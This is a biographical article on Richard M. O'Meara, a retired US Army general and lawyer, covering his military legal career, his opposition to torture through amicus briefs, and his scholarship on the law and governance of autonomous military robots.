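# Richard M. O'Meara: soldier, lawyer and writer on the governance of military robots

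## Army officer, military lawyer and trial attorney

Richard M. O'Meara is a retired brigadier general of the United States Army, a former trial lawyer and a university teacher of international law. He began writing about the rules for military robots around 2010, after some 35 years of military service and about two decades of civil litigation. Most readers will come across his name through that writing, which includes a chapter in the MIT Press collection *Robot Ethics* (2011), a co-written law review article on autonomous weapons from the same year, and the book *Governing Military Technologies in the 21st Century* (2014).

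Most of the detail about those years comes from O'Meara himself. His résumé gives the posts, dates and decorations. Seton Hall University's *New Grant and New Practitioner*, a notice of his appointment to teach a course there, repeats parts of the résumé, in places almost word for word, so it does little to confirm them. He is also easy to confuse with another general, James Scott O'Meara, a Marine who enlisted in 1979 and retired as a brigadier general in 2018, according to the American Security Project's *BGen James Scott O’Meara USMC (Ret)*.

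Richard O'Meara spent most of his service in the Army Reserve. The US Army has three components: the full-time Regular Army; the Army National Guard, whose units answer to state governors until the president calls them up; and the Army Reserve, a federal force made up mainly of part-time soldiers. A reservist typically holds a civilian job, trains about one weekend a month and two weeks a year, and goes on full-time duty when the government mobilizes the unit. This arrangement suits lawyers, who maintain their skills in private practice. According to the Army, the Reserve provides about 87 percent of the Army's legal units and about 40 percent of its attorneys.

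These attorneys belong to the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the Army's legal branch. Its officers, called judge advocates, prosecute and defend soldiers at courts-martial, handle claims against the Army, draw up wills and advise commanders. In the field, much of that advice is about the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), the international rules on how armies may fight. The rules come mainly from the Hague and Geneva Conventions and from custom, and they apply to both sides regardless of who started the war. Soldiers may aim attacks only at fighters and military objects. They may not launch an attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. They must treat prisoners and the wounded humanely.

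### Infantry, law school and courts-martial

O'Meara was an infantryman before he became a lawyer. He enlisted in 1967, became a second lieutenant the next year, served in South Vietnam in 1969 and 1970, and was a captain by 1972. He lists a Silver Star, the third-highest US decoration for valor in combat, and two Purple Hearts, which are given to soldiers wounded or killed by the enemy. He also lists three Bronze Stars, which are given for bravery or good service, an Air Medal and the Combat Infantryman's Badge. His later awards include the Distinguished Service Medal, which usually goes to senior officers. All of this comes from his résumé, which gives no dates or citations for the medals, so the action that earned the Silver Star remains unknown.

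In 1970 he taught tactics and military history at the US Military Academy at West Point. He then spent two years at the academy's preparatory school, in charge of 100 students who were trying to raise their test scores and gain admission. He earned a bachelor's degree in history from American University in 1971 and a law degree from Fordham University in 1975. O'Meara dates his service in the Judge Advocate General's Corps from 1972, three years before his law degree. The Army let some serving officers attend law school, which would explain the overlap, but his résumé does not confirm this.

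In those years, the law of war was becoming a regular part of an American military lawyer's job. In 1974, after US soldiers had massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, the Defense Department ordered a standing program to teach the rules and to see that operations complied with them. *Army Lawyers in Military Operations from Vietnam to Haiti* (Borch, 2001) is the official history of Army lawyers on operations in this period, which is nearly the same as that of O'Meara's service. O'Meara's first publications, however, dealt with courts-martial, an older part of the Corps's work.

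The earliest article, "Official Records in AWOL Cases, Does the Exception Destroy the Rule?", appeared in November 1976 in *The Army Lawyer*, the Corps's professional journal. AWOL means absent without leave, a common military charge. To prove it, a prosecutor would usually produce the morning report, on which a unit clerk recorded each day who was present and who was missing. The report is hearsay, which means an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. Courts normally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot question the person who made the statement. They make an exception for official records, on the theory that a clerk with a duty to record something will generally record it correctly.

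The exception carried a condition, which the military appeals ruling in *United States v. Bowman* (1971) restated: a record is presumed regular only if it was made according to the laws and regulations. Army rules required the clerk to enter the reporting unit in a particular box unless the organization was a separate unit. That entry was missing from both the original reports and the extract, and the judges had to decide whether the omission made the evidence inadmissible. One can see why a lawyer would ask O'Meara's question, since the hearsay rule has little effect if an exception admits the one piece of hearsay that decides the case. In many AWOL cases the morning report was nearly all of the prosecution's proof, and a defense lawyer cannot cross-examine a form.

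His second article on military justice, "Article 32 - The Useful Anachronism," appeared in February 1979 in *The Advocate*, a journal for military defense counsel. Article 32 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, then required a "thorough and impartial" investigation before any case could go to a general court-martial, the most serious kind. An investigating officer had to determine, among other things, whether the charges had enough basis in fact. The accused could attend with a lawyer, cross-examine the government's witnesses and call others. This gave defense counsel an early look at the prosecution's case and a chance to commit witnesses to an account under questioning. In 2013 Congress passed a law replacing the investigation with a narrower preliminary hearing.

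### Commands in the Reserve

In 1979 O'Meara finished a course for experienced military lawyers at the Judge Advocate General's School and began serving with the 77th US Army Reserve Command, the headquarters for reservists in and around New York City. Until 1990 he led various legal teams, some of which took part in operations in Honduras and Panama. The most serious of these was Operation Just Cause, the US invasion of Panama in December 1989, which removed the military ruler Manuel Noriega. O'Meara describes the work as "international law support" for both the US forces and the new Panamanian government. An army in that position needs quick answers on matters such as the status of captured soldiers, the handling of seized property and the limits of its own authority once a civilian government is back in office, but his résumé does not list which of these he handled.

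O'Meara next moved from legal work to operations. From 1990 to 1992, as the 77th's deputy chief of staff for operations, he directed the mobilization of 3,500 soldiers for the Gulf War (Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm) and their demobilization afterwards. Mobilizing reservists means taking them out of civilian jobs, checking their health, papers and equipment, bringing their training up to date and getting them to where the Army wants them. Demobilization reverses the process. He later wrote about whether rules work in practice, and this post may have taught him as much about that as his legal posts did.

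He returned to the law in 1993 as commander of the 4th Military Law Center in the Bronx, where he supervised and trained teams of criminal and international lawyers who had to be ready for a call-up. The unit went to Bosnia for nine months in 1997, after he had left. The center is probably an ancestor of the 4th JAG Detachment, now the 4th Legal Operations Detachment, because the number and city match, though no direct record links the two names. *New York City's 4th JAG Association celebrates Lt. Col. Michael Farkas' retirement* (Abruzzese, 2023) describes the detachment's alumni as a close group that has supplied numerous general officers. O'Meara also graduated in 1994 from the Army War College, which prepares officers for senior command.

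O'Meara gives 1996 to 2000 as his years as a brigadier general, the lowest general rank, and Seton Hall University gives the same dates. A general's promotion needs the Senate's consent, so an officer can wait some time for the rank after taking up the work, and O'Meara may have been promoted a little after he started. Late in 1996, the Army's schedule of training weekends for reserve lawyers still listed a Colonel R. O'Meara in the column for reserve generals. He was due in Seattle, San Francisco, Washington, Miami and Rolling Meadows, Illinois, over the following months. Four of those five weekends included international and operational law, the law that bears on military operations.

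O'Meara's title was Assistant to the Judge Advocate General for Operations. By his own description, he was the primary adviser to the Judge Advocate General, the Army's top uniformed lawyer, on a reserve force of 3,000 attorneys and paralegals. He analyzed budgets, prepared policy and oversaw the reservists' professional education, which included training weekends. Army regulations required reserve lawyers assigned to legal units to attend at least one a year. During the same years he taught international law subjects abroad.

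He took the post when the Army was asking more of its reserve lawyers. Michael Nardotti, who became the Judge Advocate General in October 1993, had expanded their role. The U.S. Army also rewrote its doctrine for lawyers in the field, replacing a manual from September 1991 with *Legal Support to Operations* (2000). In *Transforming the Reserve Component Jag Corps for the 21st Century*, a paper for the Army War College, Khalil (2003) judged the existing models of training and education insufficient, given how often reserve lawyers now had to mobilize and deploy. Khalil partly blamed the Army's use of three separate systems to manage lawyers in the Regular Army, the Reserve and the National Guard, with no administrative means of training them all to one standard. The attacks of September 2001 had greatly increased the demand since O'Meara's four years in the post, so these findings are not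 a fair verdict on his work, but they do show that the problem he worked on was real and continued after he left.

### When the service ended

One account says O'Meara retired from the Army Reserve in 2002, after 36 years. O'Meara himself says he served in the Judge Advocate General's Corps until 2005, and he lists "Operation Iraqi Freedom (2005)," the official name of the US war in Iraq. Seton Hall University also calls him a veteran of that operation but says he served for 35 years. Counting from 1967, his service would be 35 years if it ended in 2002 and 38 if it ended in 2005.

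The earlier date looks better. In September 2004 O'Meara signed, as a retired officer, a public letter to President George W. Bush about the abuse of prisoners, which rules out an unbroken career to 2005. The résumé itself may explain the Iraq entry. Under military experience, O'Meara lists his teaching from 1996 to 2005 for the Defense Institute of International Legal Studies, a US Defense Department school that teaches law to foreign soldiers and officials, and he names Iraq among the countries where he taught for it. So he may well have gone to Iraq in 2005 as a retired general with a teaching job, although a brief recall to duty would also fit the entry.

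### O'Meara & Hight

For nearly all of his years in the Reserve, O'Meara earned his living as a litigator. He was managing partner and principal owner of the law firm O'Meara & Hight from 1981 to 2003, and the Supreme Court of New Jersey certified him as a civil trial attorney. He usually represented defendants, judging by his membership in the International Association of Defense Counsel and the Defense Research Institute, both organizations for lawyers who defend civil suits. Insurance companies often pay for that work. He qualified for an insurance broker's license in 1986, lectured to insurance agents, and from 1993 to 2000 taught courtroom technique at several law schools for the National Institute of Trial Advocacy.

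O'Meara's writing from this period is about who pays when something goes wrong, starting with medicine. In 1979 he completed an Army course in hospital administration and published "Liability of the Anesthesiologist in the Hospital Environment" in *Medical Trial Technique Quarterly*. A year later he wrote for an American Bar Association journal on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that licenses medicines, had changed the doctor-patient relationship since the drug amendments of 1962.

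Congress passed those amendments after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. Manufacturers already had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. The amendments also required them to show, with well-controlled studies, that it worked for the purpose on its label. Doctors remained free to prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, but a doctor who was sued after doing so might have to explain the departure from the label to a jury. The FDA could therefore influence how doctors treated their patients, even though it had no power over individual treatment.

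Three practical books for lawyers and insurance professionals followed: *Proprietor's Liability Handbook* (1989), *Liability of Insurance Professionals for Errors and Omissions Claims* (1992) and *Workers Compensation Law and Practice* (1995). An errors and omissions claim is a malpractice suit against a professional, such as an insurance agent who failed to arrange the cover a client had asked for. Under workers' compensation, an injured employee receives fixed benefits without having to prove that the employer was careless, and in exchange generally gives up the right to sue.

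In 1994 O'Meara, a member of the Lawyers Alliance for Justice in Ireland, served as its inquirer in the case of a man killed and another wounded in Belfast. The group held hearings in the city on the sectarian violence behind the case, and O'Meara wrote the published opinion. The next year he lectured at Notre Dame Law School on human rights and the study of law in Northern Ireland. He also earned two master's degrees while still running the firm, one in history from Montclair State University in 1995 and one in international relations from Salve Regina University in 1999.

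## Teaching the law of war and opposing torture

O'Meara did human rights work while he ran his law firm. The 1994 case he examined in Belfast was the death of Paul Thompson and the wounding of Patrick Elley. An inquirer for a private group of lawyers cannot force witnesses to appear. He can only weigh the accounts of those who come forward and publish an opinion, hoping to press the authorities to respond. O'Meara returned to Northern Ireland often enough to write about the marching season of 2000, the summer months when Protestant parades near Catholic districts often led to violence. He also lectured in Belfast on human rights law in 2015.

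### Foreign soldiers and officials

In 1996 O'Meara began teaching for the Defense Institute of International Legal Studies in Newport, Rhode Island. The Institute sends small teams abroad to give short seminars and also runs courses in Newport. Some of its money comes from a State Department program, which Congress widened in the early 1990s to cover human rights, military justice and civilian control of armed forces. That funding probably explains why O'Meara describes some of his teaching as work for the State Department.

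He taught international law, human rights, the law of war, duties under United Nations treaties, and the rule of law. He lists programs in 13 countries: Chad, Guinea, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Cambodia, the Philippines, Thailand, Moldova, Slovenia, Ukraine, El Salvador, Peru and Iraq. One part of the résumé ends this work in 2005 and another in 2008. The later date fits better, because a court filing of November 2006, *Amicus Brief of General Merrill A. McPeak* (McPeak, Bearden and colleagues, 2006), still lists the Institute as one of his employers.

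Several of these countries were recovering from civil war or mass killing, so the teaching could be very basic. O'Meara went to Rwanda in 1998, four years after Hutu extremists had killed 800,000 or more people, most of them Tutsi. The Rwandans wanted to learn how to organize and prosecute human rights cases. "All of their lawyers were dead," he later told a student audience, according to *For Love of Country or Love of Humanity?*, Fisher's report in a campus newspaper.

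He also took part in the trials in Sierra Leone. McPeak and colleagues call him a "defense expert" before the Special Court, which the United Nations and the Sierra Leonean government set up to try those most responsible for crimes in the country's civil war. This probably means that he gave expert help to lawyers for the accused, though it could mean that he was an expert on military matters. The title of a talk he gave in Sarajevo in 2007, "War Crimes Tribunals: Square Pegs in Round Holes in the Interest of International ..." suggests that he had doubts about such courts.

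### The letter to President Bush

In April 2004, news organizations published photographs of American soldiers abusing and humiliating prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad. The photographs probably made it harder for an American to teach foreign officers about the treatment of captives.

The abuse had a history in Washington. Senator Patrick Leahy, a Democrat and a critic of the Bush administration, set it out in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2004), drawing on the military's own inquiries:

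- In February 2002 President George W. Bush decided that the Geneva Conventions did not protect al-Qaeda and Taliban prisoners.
- In August 2002 the Justice Department gave the White House a very narrow definition of torture.
- In December 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved harsher methods for the US prison at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba. They included stress positions, isolation for up to 30 days, the removal of clothing and the use of dogs to frighten prisoners.
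- In January 2003, after military lawyers had objected, Rumsfeld withdrew his approval, but interrogators in Afghanistan were already using the methods.
- In September 2003 the US commander in Iraq approved a similar list, even though the administration accepted that the Geneva Conventions applied to that war.

O'Meara and seven other retired generals and admirals sent Bush a letter dated September 7, 2004, asking for a comprehensive, independent commission to establish the facts and recommend how to deal with illegal practices. CBS News' *Retired Brass Want New Abuse Probe* names all eight, most of whom had backgrounds in military law. They included John Hutson, formerly the Navy's top lawyer, and Joseph Hoar, a Marine general who had led US forces in the Middle East. Another was James Cullen, who, like O'Meara, had commanded the 4th Military Law Center, so the two men very likely knew each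 other before the campaign began.

The officers' main complaint was that the military was investigating itself, through internal inquiries that did not require sworn testimony and could not subpoena witnesses. The most senior inquiry, led by former Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, also lacked subpoena power, and its four members came from Rumsfeld's advisory board. Lobe (2004) reported in *US retired generals call for independent torture probe* that Hutson also objected to the inquiries' failure to address the responsibility of senior commanders and civilians, which he said served to "separate culpability from responsibility." In military law a commander can be held responsible for crimes he failed to prevent, so an inquiry that examines only the guards leaves out part of the offense.

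The Pentagon replied that the Schlesinger inquiry was independent. The panel found failures at every level of command up to the Pentagon itself, which gives some support to that claim. The officers had a stronger case that the inquiry's scope was too limited. As Leahy pointed out, the panel could examine only the military and not the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which ran its own interrogations under different rules. Bush never appointed the commission.

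The letter came out two months before a presidential election, and two of the signers, Hoar and Vice Admiral Lee Gunn, had publicly opposed Bush's reelection. CBS News did not report that O'Meara had done so. In 2008 he was involved in the presidential campaign of John McCain, a Republican senator who had been tortured as a prisoner in North Vietnam.

### The Hamdan brief

The retired officers also supported a lawsuit by Salim Ahmed Hamdan, a Yemeni who had been Osama bin Laden's driver. Hamdan was awaiting trial at Guantanamo before a military commission, a special court of officers that Bush had created by order. He sued Rumsfeld, arguing that the commission violated the Geneva Conventions. The officers filed an amicus curiae ("friend of the court") brief, in which people outside a lawsuit offer the judges legal arguments.

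O'Meara's résumé dates his brief in the case to 2004, and it is the only source that places him in a filing that year. He may well have signed the brief that a group of retired officers filed that September, but the filing that certainly carries his name is dated November 17, 2006. In it, McPeak and colleagues say only that "some of the amici" had joined the earlier brief. The docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Salim Ahmed Hamdan, Petitioner v. Donald H. Rumsfeld* (2005) records briefs from "Retired Generals and Admirals" without a full list of names.

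Between the two filings, the trial court sided with Hamdan in 2004, an appeals court reversed that ruling in July 2005, and the Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to three in June 2006. Congress responded with the Military Commissions Act of 2006, which authorized new commissions and barred anyone from invoking the Geneva Conventions as a source of rights in a lawsuit against the United States or its officials. The case then went back to the trial court, where the government asked the judge to dismiss it.

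Six retired generals and admirals, including O'Meara, and a former CIA officer opposed the motion. They first argued that courts presume a statute does not affect pending cases unless Congress clearly says so. Congress had said so in other parts of the Act, and it had dropped a clause from an earlier bill that would have made the whole law retroactive. On this reading, the ban on Geneva claims did not apply to Hamdan's pending case.

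They next argued from habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge decide whether his detention is lawful. The Constitution allows Congress to suspend that right only in a rebellion or invasion. They said the Act was an unlawful suspension if it kept a prisoner from raising a treaty violation in any court. A judge could avoid that conclusion by reading the words "as a source of rights" narrowly. Hamdan could then still claim the same protections under the customary law of war, which contains many of the Geneva rules.

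They also argued that Congress must say so plainly if it means to abandon a treaty, and that the Act's supporters had denied any such aim. McCain had told the Senate that the conventions were "preserved intact." They added that Congress could not declare that the new commissions met the Geneva standard of a "regularly constituted court," because judges decide what a treaty means.

Despite the brief, the judge dismissed the lawsuit in December 2006, ruling that the Act had removed his power to hear it. But in 2008, in *Boumediene v. Bush*, the Supreme Court struck down the Act's bar on habeas cases from Guantanamo because it unconstitutionally suspended habeas corpus. The decision vindicated the officers' worry about this but left open whether a prisoner could rely on the Geneva Conventions once in court.

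O'Meara also signed a brief in the case of Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, whom the government accused of planning the attack on the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen in 2000. Military commissions may try only war crimes, which can be committed only during a war. The five officers who signed the brief argued that neither the president nor Congress had recognized hostilities in Yemen until September 2003 at the earliest, according to Human Rights First's *Retired JAGs File Amicus Brief in Support of al-Nashiri’s Ninth Circuit Appeal*. The appeals court ruled against al-Nashiri in 2013 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding when the war had begun.

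### Honor, professionalism and morale

Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, brought many of these officers together, and religious organizations became their allies. In January 2006 O'Meara spoke on torture and the law at a conference at Princeton Theological Seminary in New Jersey. The conference also launched the National Religious Campaign Against Torture, according to Elsanousi's *Theology, International Law, and Torture*. George Hunsinger, a theologian at the seminary, then edited *Torture is a moral issue* (2008). Its contents list credits the chapter "Military Concerns about Torture: Honor, Professionalism, Morale" to Hutson and O'Meara, although O'Meara's résumé gives only his own name.

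The three words in that title sum up a case that retired officers were making throughout these years. The simplest part was honor, because an army that teaches its soldiers to treat prisoners humanely breaks its word when it tortures prisoners, whatever they have done. In the al-Nashiri brief, O'Meara and the other four officers similarly argued that the whole country loses moral capital when it does not keep to its own standards.

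Professionalism concerns orders and training. Soldiers need one clear rule, because a frightened 20-year-old guard cannot work out the limits of a legal memorandum. In Iraq the rules changed repeatedly, and the Army's own investigators found that some soldiers may have honestly believed their superiors condoned what they did. The officers wanted the Army's published interrogation manual to apply to every prisoner in military custody, and they worked with McCain on the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which required this.

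Morale depends partly on fairness, since troops notice when privates go to prison and their commanders do not. It also depends on how enemies treat captured Americans. McCain warned that if the United States redefined the Geneva Conventions, its adversaries would do the same. This argument is weak for al-Qaeda, which murdered captives anyway, but much stronger for a future war against another state, whose government would want to protect its own captured soldiers.

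The main argument for harsh interrogation was that it saved lives. Harwood, in *Enjoining an American Nightmare*, quotes the claim that intelligence from detainees "saved lives and prevented terrorist attacks." Some military ethicists took the argument seriously enough to look for limits. *Torture Interrogation of Terrorists*, a paper for a military ethics conference, proposed a "theory of exceptions" to the ban on torture, with cautions and warnings.

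Opponents replied that the claim was wrong or unproven. Harwood objected that it did not show whether prisoners had given the information before or after they were tortured, and added that torture provokes attacks that kill more people than torture saves. The Baptist Standard's *Torture fails to ensure national security, experts insist* (2008) reported that retired officers at a meeting in Atlanta said a policy permitting torture did not make American troops safer. Opponents also argued that torture is wrong even when it works.

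Whether harsh interrogation works remained in dispute. In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the CIA's harsh methods had not been an effective way to obtain intelligence. The CIA replied that the prisoners it interrogated had provided information that saved lives, but conceded that it could not know whether other methods would have produced the same information. The argument from honor, professionalism and morale is useful because it does not depend on whether torture works. But it may not persuade someone who believes torture will stop a bombing tomorrow, since they may think stopping the attack matters more than the army's honor.

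In 2008 O'Meara spoke at public forums on interrogation at the University of South Carolina and The Citadel, a military college in Charleston. On January 22, 2009, President Barack Obama signed orders to close the Guantanamo prison within a year and to require all US interrogators, including the CIA's, to follow the Army manual. O'Meara lists himself as a participant in the White House ceremony. Human Rights First's *Letter from Retired Military Leaders to President Obama* (2014) confirms that many of the retired officers stood behind Obama in the Oval Office that day. The prison stayed open, but in 2015 Congress wrote the interrogation rule into law.

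### Patriotism and the end of wars

That September O'Meara spoke on nationalism and human rights at Marywood University, a Catholic university in Pennsylvania. Fisher reports that he defended the nation-state as the form of government people prefer and as a means of guaranteeing security, which he considered the most basic human right. But he warned that when people love their country so much that they see outsiders as less than human, any cruelty seems permissible. His examples included the mass killings in Rwanda and Cambodia, and a taxi driver in Northern Ireland whom paramilitaries had killed for being Catholic. He also put on an American Civil War uniform and read the story of John Patrick Joy, an Irish famine survivor who had joined the US Army. O'Meara is a keen reenactor and has written a one-man play about Joy.

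Around the same time, he wrote about how to end a war justly. Traditional just war theory covers when a state may go to war and how it may fight. *Jus post bellum*, Latin for justice after war, is a more recent addition that deals with peace terms, the punishment of war criminals and the victor's duties to the defeated. O'Meara published a journal article on it in 2011, "Jus Post Bellum: Reflections on the Right Way to End a War," and a chapter on "war closure" in the *Routledge Handbook of Ethics and War* in 2013.

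Writers disagree most about how much a victor owes. On a narrow view, the winner should restore order, avoid revenge and leave. The law of occupation is closer to this view, since the Hague rules of 1907 require an occupying army to respect the country's existing laws unless it is absolutely prevented from doing so. On a broader view, an army that has destroyed a government must help to build a decent one, or the war may soon start again. That can mean years of foreign rule, which local people may come to hate. Trials also pose a dilemma, because a leader who expects prosecution has less reason to stop fighting, but an amnesty leaves the victims without justice.

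O'Meara had seen more of these problems than most academics who write about them. He had advised the new government of Panama after the 1989 invasion and taught law in Rwanda after the genocide. In 2009 he gave a paper on programs in West Africa that disarm former fighters and help them return to civilian life.

### Rutgers and Seton Hall

O'Meara gradually moved from his law firm to university teaching. He taught history and politics at Monmouth University in New Jersey from 2000 to 2006 and spent a year as an assistant professor at Kean University. In 2005 he joined the Division of Global Affairs at Rutgers University in Newark as visiting faculty. His courses there included war and genocide, the legacy of the Nuremberg trials and the "American way of war." From 2007 he also taught about war crimes and the Holocaust at what is now Stockton University.

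He earned his doctorate from the Rutgers division in 2011, in about his sixth year of teaching there and soon after a fellowship at the US Naval Academy. He directed the division from 2016 to 2018 and says he rewrote its entire master's and doctoral curriculum. In 2017 and 2018 he also directed its Center for the Study of Emergent Threats in the 21st Century. Seton Hall University mentions both directorships in its notice of his appointment to the School of Diplomacy and International Relations, where he began teaching in 2020. He started with a graduate class in international security, filling in for a semester while its usual teacher, Sara Moller, organized a workshop on US alliances in Asia.

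## The assessment of rules for military robots, 2009 to 2012

O'Meara took up the subject of military robots in 2009, when he began a year as a resident fellow at the US Naval Academy in Annapolis, Maryland. The academy trains officers for the Navy and the Marine Corps. Its Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership brings civilian scholars and military professionals together to study one topic. They attend a weekly seminar, do research, teach some classes and publish their results, according to the center's *Fellowship Program*.

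The topic for 2009–10 was "Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies." In a summary reprinted in Congressional Digest's *Ethical Ramifications of New Military Technologies* (2013), the center explained that it chose the topic because ethical thinking seldom keeps up with the deployment of new systems. The Ira A. Fulton Schools of Engineering reported in *Studying social impacts of emerging military technology* (2009) that Braden Allenby, an engineering professor, was also a fellow that year. Allenby was the founding chair of the Consortium on Emerging Technologies, Military Operations and National Security (CETMONS), a research group set up by the Stockdale Center and ethics centers at Arizona State University and Case Western Reserve University. O'Meara joined its working group on autonomous robots.

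The year ended with the McCain Conference in Annapolis on April 22 and 23, 2010, which ASU News' *Garreau to attend McCain Conference at Naval Academy* (2010) describes as the culmination of research at five universities and military schools. It covered unmanned systems, enhanced soldiers, non-lethal weapons and cyberwarfare. O'Meara's paper was "Contemporary Governance Architecture Regarding Emerging Military Robotics Technology." Governance architecture means all the laws, treaties, professional codes and watchdog bodies that bear on a technology. According to the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership's *Research Home*, the center passes the conference's recommendations to the Secretary of the Navy and the heads of the Navy and Marine Corps. The fellows therefore had a direct route to the people who buy and field weapons, though their recommendations were not binding.

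### A chapter and a joint article

O'Meara published a chapter in 2011 under almost the same title, "Contemporary Governance Architecture Regarding Robotics Technologies: An Assessment." In *Robot ethics*, Lin, Abney and Bekey placed it after three chapters on robots in war and just before one on how the law might treat robots.

In June of that year, eleven members of the CETMONS robotics group, including O'Meara and Allenby, published a longer article on the subject in the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*. The lead author was Gary Marchant, a law professor, according to ASU News' *Article by law professor looks at implications of lethal autonomous military robots* (2011). The others included philosophers, a Navy lawyer and Ronald Arkin, who designs robots.

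In *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011), Marchant, Allenby and colleagues credit the background material to a book by Arkin but otherwise do not say who wrote which part. O'Meara may well have drafted much of Part IV, which assesses the existing rules. Its main conclusion contains the words "contemporary governance architecture regarding," which also open the titles of his paper and chapter, and a footnote cites the 1962 drug amendments, the subject of his 1980 article. These similarities suggest that he drafted it but do not prove it, and all eleven authors signed the whole text.

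The article is about lethal autonomous robots, robotic weapons that can use deadly force without human control or intervention. Some weapons already came close. The Navy's Phalanx gun can find, track and fire on a target by itself. The Aegis system, which controls weapons on Navy ships, has four settings, ranging from one where people make every firing decision to one where the system does whatever it calculates will save the ship.

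Marchant and colleagues expected armies to go further because radio links can fail in battle and people react too slowly for the fastest weapons. They set out Arkin's argument that robots might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, because robots feel no fear or anger and, with no need to protect themselves, can hold their fire when a target is uncertain. They also reported the opposing view of Noel Sharkey, a robotics expert, who wrote that no computer system could tell fighters from innocent people at close quarters. They did not choose between the two views, and in 2011 nobody had the evidence to settle the question.

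### Four marks of good governance

No law or treaty dealt specifically with military robots. Instead there was a patchwork of older rules, which Marchant and colleagues judged by four marks they found in systems that people actually obey:

- The rules set clear expectations, so people know what problem they are supposed to solve.
- The aims are realistic, given existing politics, culture and law.
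- Everyone with a stake has some part in making the rules.
- Somebody can measure the results and improve the rules.

This list omits enforcement and accountability, although the article cites a United Nations list of good governance that includes accountability. A code that nobody enforces could therefore still have all four marks.

The authors began with professional codes. American civil engineers promise to put public safety first, but most codes deal with clients, competitors and privacy, and barely cover the wider effects of a technology. In 1998 some engineering graduates at Berkeley went further and pledged never to use their education for any purpose intended to harm people. The pledge is clear, but taken literally it rules out nearly all weapons work, so an army could hardly adopt it. South Korea had proposed a code of ethics for robots but had not settled its terms, and the code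 seemed mainly concerned with social problems such as addiction to robots.

Campaign groups provide another check. They collect evidence about a technology, present it to the public and legislators, and help journalists understand it. This works less well for weapons because armies keep much of the relevant evidence secret.

US law was decentralized and tended to react after something had gone wrong. It left innovation mostly to competition and regulated the worst results. The article found no urgency in Washington about changing this, and quoted as evidence a 2008 report in which the president's science advisers saw no ethical concerns unique to nanotechnology and no need for new principles. The report is only indirect evidence about robots, because they raise the question of who decides to kill.

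International law was the most developed layer. Treaties covered biological and chemical weapons, land mines, blinding lasers and several other weapons, although the United States had not joined every treaty. Broader principles covered all weapons, including those not yet invented.

The article concluded that the existing architecture appeared "wholly inadequate to the task," but also that it gave governments a good deal to build on. These judgments are compatible. For example, a general rule against attacking civilians already applies to military robots, but it does not specify how reliably a robot must recognize a civilian.

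### A robot that misses a surrender

Marchant and colleagues identify five principles in the law of armed conflict. To see how they work, suppose a robot guards the edge of a base with instructions to fire on armed intruders. An enemy soldier walks toward it at dusk with a rifle on his back, waving a white shirt. The robot detects the rifle but not the shirt, and fires. The Hague rules of 1907 forbid killing an enemy who has surrendered, so a human sentry who understood the signal and fired anyway would commit a war crime.

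The ban on superfluous injury covers weapons whose design causes needless suffering. In the 1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, developed a medical test for identifying such weapons. One criterion would have excluded weapons that killed more than 25 percent of casualties in the field or more than 5 percent of those who reached a hospital. The United States and other countries rejected the test because it did not account for military need. The sentry robot does not violate the ban, since it fires ordinary bullets, which cause the same wounds whether a person or a machine fires them.

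Military necessity permits force that the law does not otherwise forbid and that an army needs to make the enemy submit quickly. The soldier was already submitting, so killing him achieved nothing. The shot therefore violated the principle, but that does not make it wrong to guard the base with robots, which the army may still have good reason to do.

Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, does not affect an attack on a lone soldier in an empty field. If the soldier were in a crowded street, the robot or its commander would also have to consider the people behind him.

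Under the principle of discrimination, a soldier who has surrendered is no longer a military target. An army that deploys a robot with no ability to recognize surrender has a very weak legal case. A robot that usually recognizes a white flag but fails in poor light is harder to judge. Human sentries also make honest mistakes, which the law does not normally treat as crimes, and the law sets no acceptable error rate for sentries or robots.

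Command responsibility, a superior's liability for crimes he failed to prevent, depends on what he could foresee. An officer who posted the robot knowing from tests that it missed white flags could be liable, while one who had no warning probably would not be. The doctrine also normally assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a robot cannot have a guilty mind. The philosopher Robert Sparrow found serious difficulties with blaming the programmer, the commander or the machine. Marchant and colleagues take no position on his argument, but they suggest that liability might "reach back" to a civilian programmer who never wrote code to recognize surrender.

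The best time to find the fault is before the robot is deployed. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to conduct a weapons review, which checks whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The reviewers need the technical description and evidence of how the weapon performs. For the sentry, they could have volunteers carry white flags or raise their hands as they approach an unloaded robot, in rain and at night, and count the failures.

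The review also has weaknesses, since states review their own weapons and do not have to publish the results. A robot that learns from experience may also behave differently a year after it passes the review. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind the country. The Defense Department has still required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974. The article suggests that the protocol could still become the international standard.

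In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island tried to surrender to an unarmed Pioneer drone by waving makeshift white flags. The drone was checking the damage done by a US battleship's guns, and the soldiers hoped to avoid another shelling. A person watching the drone's pictures could understand the flags, but with a fully autonomous weapon there might be nobody to see them.

Marchant and colleagues concluded that the principles were unlikely to control lethal robots on their own, because their meaning was ambiguous and their legal status was uncertain. They are right about the ambiguity, as the sentry case shows. Their point about legal status is weaker, at least for discrimination and proportionality, which bind every state as customary law.

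### The case for a treaty

Sharkey, Sparrow, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro had already founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in September 2009. It campaigned for a stronger remedy, a binding treaty like those on nuclear and biological weapons. ICRAC also wanted to keep military robots out of space and prevent any robot from carrying nuclear weapons. A year later, most of the experts at a workshop it organized in Berlin called for a ban on developing, acquiring, deploying and using autonomous robot weapons.

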